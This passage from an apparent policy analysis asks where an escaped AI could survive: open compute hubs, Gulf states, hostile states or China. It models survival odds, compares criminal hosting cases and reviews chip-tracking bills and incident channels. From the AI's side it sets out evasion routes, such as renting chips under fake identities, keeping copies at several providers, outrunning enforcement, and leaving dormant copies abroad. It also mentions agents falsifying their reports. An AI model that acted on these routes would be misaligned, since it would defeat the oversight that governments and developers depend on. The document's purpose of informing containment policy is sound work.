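That protection covers only one route to a shutdown, because the host's own officials could still find the AI and would have strong reasons to shut it down. Iran, North Korea and Russia all watch their networks closely for spies and dissidents. An American-made model that sent encrypted traffic abroad and moved money through accounts with no real owner would look like a foreign intelligence operation, and officials might not care whether a human was behind it.

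These governments would also want the chips back, because in a country with only a few hundred or a few thousand good chips, a weapons laboratory or a bank is probably waiting to use them. A cloud company in Johor might be happy to keep an unusual customer who pays on time, but a ministry gains nothing from an unknown program running on its own machines.

A country hostile to the United States might also offer a rogue AI less protection from military attack. The United States was already at war with Iran in 2026, and Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf showed that they can be targets. The United States would presumably be more willing to bomb a data center in Iran than one in Malaysia. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb data centers there would be much less credible.

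### When the government knows

If the government doesn't know the AI is there, as assumed so far, its hostility to Washington doesn't help the AI until somebody raises the alarm. Officials might then take an American warning for a trick and ignore it, which would help the AI. They might also search their own servers without telling Washington what they found. If they found the AI, they could delete it, take it over or leave it alone, and the country would still be a refuge only in the last case.

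A government might instead knowingly shelter an AI for its own use. For example, Russian intelligence could get a copy of an advanced American model and run it on Russian chips to break into foreign networks. This could be extremely dangerous, and Washington would have no way to demand a shutdown. But Russian officers would choose the AI's targets and could cut its power, so it would be a stolen weapon under human control rather than a rogue AI. Protecting against it mostly means keeping model weights secure and defending networks against hostile states.

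The distinction gets harder to apply if the officers have less control than they think. They might rely on the AI's reports of what it is doing, which it could falsify, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case. The AI might also have copies in other countries that the officers don't know about, so they could switch off the copies in Moscow but not the others. In practice, the test is whether the officers could stop the AI if they wanted to, and whether they or the AI decide what it does next.

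A government might also knowingly tolerate an AI it doesn't control. Western governments have long accused Russia of letting criminal hackers operate as long as they attack only foreigners. A rogue AI that stole from American banks and left Russian ones alone might get the same treatment. This is the strongest argument for expecting a rogue AI to find refuge in a hostile state, because the AI would remain rogue while the state protected it from outsiders.

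The comparison with hackers is imperfect, because Russian police know where the hackers live and can arrest them if they attack the wrong target. They would have no similar control over an AI with copies abroad, and they couldn't be confident that it would keep to the bargain. A cautious government would want to control such a system or get rid of it. The bargain is more plausible if officials are corrupt or underestimate the AI.

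A government could also help an AI without housing it, by supplying money, false documents and a front company so that the AI could rent chips in a country that has plenty. The government's own shortage of chips would then matter much less, but the AI would again have to pass foreign cloud companies' checks.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute differ, but all are far larger than the amount in a US chip approval for the Gulf. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 EFLOPS (788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second) for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected the total to pass 1,000 EFLOPS, or just over a million H100s, by the end of the year.

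Epoch's work on smuggling implies a higher total for China, around 2 million H100 equivalents. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 of these through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods, tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and estimating how many dealers were reselling inside China, and the results largely overlapped. If official statistics leave out most smuggled chips, that could explain much of the difference between the two totals.

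| Computing power | In H100s | Compared with one Gulf approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| One large model | 96 | 0.1% |
| The two Yandex clusters | 690 | 0.8% |
| 35,000 GB300s, as approved for G42 or Humain | 88,000 | 100% |
| China, official total for June 2025 | 800,000 | 9 times |
| China, total implied by Epoch for the end of 2025 | 2 million | 23 times |

None of these figures is precise. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on China's verified clusters as a lower bound because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch withholds the names of Chinese systems on its cluster list, so outsiders can't use the list to tell who runs a particular machine.

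Trade records support the view that smuggling is extensive. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS could identify by name. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how customs officials classify goods.

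China therefore has enough chips for a rogue AI to grow as well as survive. Like Malaysia, it has a large commercial cloud industry. But the government is directing much of the expansion, and Chinese law requires people to register for many online services under their real identities. A rogue AI could get around this rule with the help of a willing or deceived human, as it could elsewhere, but the Chinese government has far more capacity to search for it than Malaysia's does.

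Smuggled chips could make a foreign investigation harder. A Chinese data center that bought its chips from a smuggler would not want to send server records to American officials, whatever the reason for the request. It might be less reluctant to cooperate with Chinese police, since the smuggling broke American law.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told President Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. Xi's position, quoted in the title, is that AI should always develop under human control.

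The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The same story reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

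Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the US-China AI incident reporting channel before the summit. Officials meeting in New York discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. By mid-November Bessent was saying either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

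Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

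The military understanding has little bearing on a rogue AI in a commercial data center, because it concerns what armed forces let their own systems decide. "Misuse" and "abuse" also refer to what people do with AI. Xi's general statement comes closer, since a rogue AI isn't under human control, but it is a principle and doesn't commit China to shutting anything down.

### Asking Beijing to shut down an AI

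Suppose an American model escaped and the FBI traced some of its copies to servers in Shanghai. As Bessent describes it, the channel is meant for this kind of incident, and the United States would use it to warn China. American officials would at least have somebody to call. They have no comparable arrangement with North Korea for AI incidents.

China would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, and poor relations would make that difficult. BIS's rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and BIS blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary a few days later. A request to switch off servers at a leading Chinese technology company could look like another attempt to hold China back. Washington would probably have to share technical evidence to overcome that suspicion.

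The United States might not want to tell Beijing where the rogue copies are, because that would also reveal the location of an advanced American model's weights, perhaps those of a model that no American company had released. Chinese officials could shut down the copies and keep the weights for study. The AI would no longer be rogue, but the United States would have given a rival one of its most valuable technologies. American officials might argue about this for days before telling Beijing, and the AI could use the time to spread.

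The problem would be smaller with an open-weight model, because China could already download it. It would also be smaller if the AI was attacking Chinese targets. Beijing would then have its own evidence and reason to act, and might already be looking for the servers.

Once China's leaders decided that an AI was a threat to them, they could probably act faster than Malaysia. They could demand a company's customer records without waiting for a new law, and few Chinese cloud companies would refuse an order from the security services. The US government might still be unable to confirm that every copy of the AI had been deleted, because no published agreement between the US and China gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centers.

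## Hubs and hostile states compared as refuges

A hostile state that ignores US demands protects a rogue AI only after someone has found it. Until then, the AI needs enough chips and access to them, and a hub offers more of both. Which is the better refuge therefore depends on how long the AI could stay hidden and what the host would do once it knew.

### The countries side by side

The table includes the United States because most of the world's AI chips are there.

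| Country | AI computing power | Can a stranger rent it? | What providers must tell the government about end users | What Washington can see | What Washington can cut off, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 200 MW due in 2026, 5 GW planned | Mostly through large cloud companies | No published duty | American cloud companies' records, and whatever G42 shares | Accounts at American companies, perhaps within a day; G42's own cloud only through Abu Dhabi |
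| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s approved | Mostly through large cloud companies | No published duty | American cloud companies' records and license reports | Accounts at American companies, perhaps within a day; the next chip license |
| Malaysia | 1.4 GW, including ordinary servers | Yes, from many providers | Nothing | Little about chips imported before November 2026 | New chips quickly; existing accounts only with local help |
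| Russia | At least 690 H100s' worth | Mainly if it passes as Russian | Whatever the security services demand | Very little | Nothing |
| Iran and North Korea | Unknown, probably small | Hardly | Whatever the security services demand | Very little | Nothing, short of sabotage or attack |
| China | 800,000 to 2 million H100s' worth | Yes, with a real identity | Real identities for many online services | Very little | Nothing directly, but it can warn Beijing |
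| United States | About 72% of the world total since 2022 | Yes | Mostly left to providers | Company records, through the courts | Any account, within hours or days |

The Saudi entry may understate what providers have to report, because the license conditions are secret.

### The argument for each

A rogue AI trying to survive would want roughly the same service as a small foreign company: about a hundred chips, billed monthly, with few questions asked. Companies in a hub sell that service, and Malaysia doesn't require anyone to tell the government who the end user is. A hub's government could also protect the AI unintentionally if officials believed they had no law to use, as Malaysia's trade minister did about Speedmatrix, or if they waited for a formal request that another government never sent.

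Protection of this kind can disappear quickly, which is the main argument for a hostile state as a refuge. Malaysian buyers began needing a license three days after BIS issued its November rule, whereas North Korea has refused American demands under three successive leaders. An AI in Johor would be safe until somebody brought the authorities good evidence, but North Korean authorities might never act on evidence from Washington.

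### A rough formula

The four requirements of a refuge can go into one rough estimate of the chance that a rogue AI population lasts a year in a given country:

chance of lasting a year = c × a × (1 − d × s)

Here c is the chance that the country has enough suitable chips, and a is the chance that the AI gets to use them. d is the chance that somebody finds the AI within the year, and s is the chance that the host then shuts it down. The formula multiplies d by s because a shutdown requires both, so the AI can avoid one either by staying hidden or by having a host that refuses to act.

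Nobody has data on these chances, so the numbers below are only illustrations. They are for a small population that runs one large model on 96 H100s.

| | Open hub | Supervised hub | Hostile state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enough chips (c) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gets access (a) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Somebody finds it (d) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Host then shuts it down (s) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lasts a year | 23% | 6% | 7% |

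The open hub resembles Malaysia, the supervised hub resembles the Gulf states, and the hostile state resembles Russia, Iran or North Korea. China would fit best in the middle column because it has many chips and close policing. The calculation for the open hub is 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.23, and for the hostile state it is 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.066.

We put the chance that the hostile state shuts the AI down at 30% because its own security services may find the AI and would have their own reasons to delete it. Someone who expects those services to be harsher would use a higher number, which would make the hostile state look like a worse refuge.

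### What would reverse the ranking

Even if the hostile state never shut the AI down, the AI's chance of lasting a year there would rise only to 8%, because it would still have trouble getting onto the chips. The state would still be a worse refuge than a hub, but it would become the better one if the AI's chance of getting access there rose above 35%. That could happen if an intelligence service or a corrupt official installed the AI and then lost control of it.

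The hostile state would be a better refuge than the open hub if customer checks at the hub cut the AI's chance of access from 50% to below 14%. Better detection at the hub could have the same effect, but the chance of finding the AI within a year would have to exceed 96%.

The assumption that matters most is how long the AI needs to last. If the yearly chances stay the same, the chance of surviving n years is:

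c × a × (1 − d × s)ⁿ

An AI that has found chips has a 46% chance of surviving each year in the open hub and an 82% chance in the hostile state. The hostile state therefore becomes the likelier refuge after a little more than three years. After five years, an AI has a 3% chance of still being in the hostile state and a 1% chance of being in the hub. Whether people worry about a rogue AI in North Korea or in Johor may depend on whether they are thinking about decades or next year.

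This assumes that an AI can't come back after a shutdown, but in a rental market it might. Suppose the AI had copies at three unconnected providers in open hubs and replaced any it lost. Its chance of keeping at least one for a year would be 1 − 0.54³, or 84%, about as good as the hostile state's protection. It would pay about $2.5 million a year at the Paris post's price of $1 per chip-hour. The 84% is probably too high, since investigators who found one copy would learn things that helped them find the others. Even so, an AI could make up for unreliable hosts by using several of them.

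### Would a hub's cooperation be enough?

The hubs want more American chips, so they would probably act on good evidence of a rogue AI. G42 once sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security, nearly three times the number the US approved for it in November 2025.

The formula already assumes that a hub shuts the AI down in 90% of the cases where someone finds it. Raising that to 100% lowers the AI's chance of lasting a year in the open hub only from 23% to 20%. Most of the AI's chance of survival comes from the 40% of cases in which nobody finds it, and a government's willingness to shut it down makes no difference in those.

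Enforcement also has to be fast. A 5-terabyte model takes about 11 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and Malaysia and a landlord took about a day just to start cutting off Speedmatrix. An AI that had noticed the investigation could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after an escape when a highly capable AI still depends on computers that investigators can identify. After that, it may have built up copies elsewhere. A hub's cooperation is most useful in this early period, when officials are also likely to have the least evidence.

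Large data centers are easy to find, since satellites can spot a 100-megawatt building and its power company knows about it. But 96 H100-class chips are a tiny part of such a site, and nothing visible from outside would show which customer was an AI.

The objection is much stronger against a population that tries to grow. A population that needed 35,000 GB300s would be among the largest tenants in any hub, and landlords, lenders and journalists would want to know who it was. A hostile state might not have that many chips at all. If the chance of getting that many chips in the open hub fell to 5% and the chance of detection rose to 95%, the population's chance of lasting a year there would be 0.7%. If a hostile state had only a 5% chance of having enough chips, the chance of lasting a year there would be 0.4%.

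### Why leave the United States?

An AI that escaped from an American company would already be in the United States, which has more providers and ordinary customers than any other country. If it only needs to go unnoticed, it has no special reason to move abroad.

The formula supports this. Suppose American providers are as easy to fool as Malaysian ones, and US authorities always shut down an AI they find. The chance of lasting a year in the US is then 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 1), or 20%, compared with 23% in the open hub, so moving abroad adds three percentage points. Location matters more over five years, when the AI would be twice as likely to last in the hub, though its chance there would be only 1%.

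So the case for hubs as refuges depends on their customer checks being weaker than American ones. If American cloud companies became much stricter about identifying customers and Malaysian ones did not, the AI would have a good reason to leave. At present the difference may be small.

A foreign hub also gives a rogue AI some protection against being shut down. A US court can order an American company to hand over records for servers in several states, but investigators following an AI from Virginia to Johor would need the Malaysian government's help. The AI could keep most of its copies in the United States and a few in foreign hubs, so shutting down the American ones would not eliminate it.

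### Where criminals rent servers

Criminals have long rented servers from companies known as bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints from victims and police and keep the servers running. Many of the best-known hosts have links to Russia, but they have often put their servers in countries that cooperate with the police.

McColo, a host for some of the world's largest spam operations, kept its servers in San Jose, California. In November 2008, Brian Krebs of The Washington Post sent evidence about McColo to the two carriers that connected it to the internet. One cut it off within an hour of investigating, and spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds. A few days later, McColo got back online for some hours through another carrier, and a spam network apparently used the time to move its control servers to Russia.

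German police took much longer to act against CyberBunker, which hosted drug markets from a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach. They investigated for nearly five years before raiding it in September 2019. Renting out servers is legal, so prosecutors had to show what the operators knew about their customers. The court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organization but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes.

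Zservers, a company based in the Siberian city of Barnaul, rented servers to the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam in February 2025, after investigating for more than a year. That November they seized about 250 physical servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer from another host, which had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022.

Hosts inside Russia have lasted longer. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a St. Petersburg company, in November 2025. Its operator had sold bulletproof hosting for more than a decade. Western police could not seize his Russian servers, so their governments targeted his money and his foreign suppliers. Russian police do sometimes act against hosts for their own reasons. In April 2025 they arrested the heads of Aeza, another St. Petersburg host, over a drug market that served Russians.

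These cases fit the idea that a cooperative country is slow to find a problem tenant but quick to remove it, while an uncooperative one may leave it alone indefinitely. They also suggest that the yearly risks in the formula are too high. If a shutdown took three years on average in a cooperative country and ten in Russia, the yearly risks would be about one in three and one in ten. With those numbers, the hostile state would overtake the open hub after six years instead of three.

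A handful of cases can't establish an average, though, and they exclude the hosts that police never found. Bulletproof hosts also advertise, which a rogue AI would have no reason to do. Russia has plenty of the ordinary servers that criminals need but few AI chips, so its appeal to ransomware groups doesn't show that an AI could find computing power there.

### Naming the end user

If cloud companies had to find out and report who was behind each account, a rogue AI would find it harder to open and keep one. Suppose that in the open hub such a rule cut the chance of access from 50% to 30% and raised the chance of detection from 60% to 80%. The AI's chance of lasting a year would then fall from 23% to about 8%, almost as low as in the hostile state. No other measure under discussion would affect both access and detection so directly.

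None of the three hubs has published such a rule, and neither Malaysia's planned law nor the November rule on remote access would amount to one.

Nvidia has gone further than the governments in one respect. On November 30, 2026, it said that neoclouds in other countries would have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The program can keep track of a company's chips so that US officials can audit them. Tracking would help an auditor find chips missing from a warehouse, but it would help find a rogue AI only if somebody also matched the chips to customers.

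*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommended that governments share more information about AI risks, track computing resources, and consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents. A reporting duty for cloud companies would be especially useful in a hub, where a provider that found something strange might otherwise close the account quietly and let the AI rent elsewhere.

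### Location checks and the bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips are still where they should be. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three methods: on-site audits or inventories, certification by American companies that keep control of the chips, and signals between a chip and a trusted server. The Commerce Department could also accept others.

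The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometers

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be in Johor. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

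*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that chip tracking has already been demonstrated on H100s. The chip industry is divided, or at least inconsistent, on whether it is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

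The committee version of March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that this is too slow. Rehman also points out that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors came. The second objection is a good one if Commerce relies on inspections, but it matters less if Commerce relies on signals, which a server could send at any time.

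By early December the bill was close to passing. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had reported that it might go into the Senate's annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

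Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the defense package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet released the final text. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, the checks might not be mandatory until December 2027.

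A location check would mostly make hostile states worse refuges for a rogue AI. It would make chips harder to smuggle, so those states would have fewer of them. If that lowered their chance of having enough chips from 80% to 50%, the AI's chance of lasting a year there would fall from 7% to 4%. Its chance in the open hub would stay at 23%, because a chip it rents in Johor is in its approved location and would pass the check.

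One version of the text, an amendment to the House defense bill from Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), might reach further. It would have the Commerce Department look for ways to tell whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, and access could include remote use. But an AI that rents chips through a company with no Chinese ties might not be accessing them illegally under export law.

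The bill also would not give Washington a way to turn chips off remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that nothing in the bill may be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. Nvidia had campaigned against kill switches and backdoors, and there is a good reason to avoid them, since an attacker who took control of one could disable data centers all over the world. But without one, even a chip that Washington could locate to within a few hundred kilometers would keep running until somebody on site turned it off.

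### Whom to call

Cutting off an account in another country requires somebody who can order it and somebody who can carry it out. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents but haven't said who will staff it. The hubs seem to have no such channel, at least publicly. The Federal Register describes the job of BIS's officer in the UAE as watching trade in sensitive goods and stopping procurement networks from diverting them.

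RAND's robot insurgency exercise, which groups of current and former officials and analysts played four times in 2025, gives an idea of what would go wrong without such arrangements. According to RAND, participants wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for one. They also expected the government to depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

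The players thought that fighting a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, whereas they would have wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack. But they identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. An agreement with a hub could start with that step, because the host would not have to agree with Washington about who was responsible before disconnecting a few servers.

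Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An official in Kuala Lumpur who gets a call from the FBI would therefore have no clear threshold to apply. An agreement would need to settle in advance what evidence is enough, which official can give the order, and whom to contact at each large provider. It should also require providers to keep their records, since these may show where the other copies are.

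Gruetzemacher proposes global agreements of this kind so that several countries could shut systems down at the same time. Otherwise, an AI that loses its servers in one country can keep running in another. The proposal dates from May 2026, and no government has publicly adopted it.

Such agreements would do less than customer checks to stop a rogue AI from surviving for a year, because the hubs would probably act without them once they had proof. They could help more with containment, because an AI with a 5-terabyte model may not have time to finish copying itself again if a provider suspends its account within an hour.

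### If the host refuses

According to Gruetzemacher, if an AI spread across borders, either governments would coordinate or some would violate others' sovereignty. Washington would face the second possibility if a hostile state refused to act.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three ways the United States might act alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. The first is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

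The second option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organizations that run the root of its address system are in the United States, so the US government might be able to disable that system. But computers can reach each other without it, and the physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, active or planned. The third option is to release another AI to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative, and the new AI could also get out of control.

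None of these is a realistic way to stop an AI running on a hundred chips in a North Korean ministry. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, but notes that they would probably be better when the target is known. In a hub, the operator or the power company could cut the power on request. In a hostile state, doing so might take sabotage or a military strike, so Washington would act only if the threat were much more serious. This is the best reason to worry about hostile states, even if an AI is less likely to establish itself there.

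An AI could also use a hostile state to store copies of itself without running there. Storing a 5-terabyte model takes a few hard drives and no AI chips. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies behind and start up again when governments relaxed their emergency measures. A copy in a country that foreign investigators can't search would be particularly hard to remove. It would still need chips to run again, so it would probably have to return to a country that had plenty of them.
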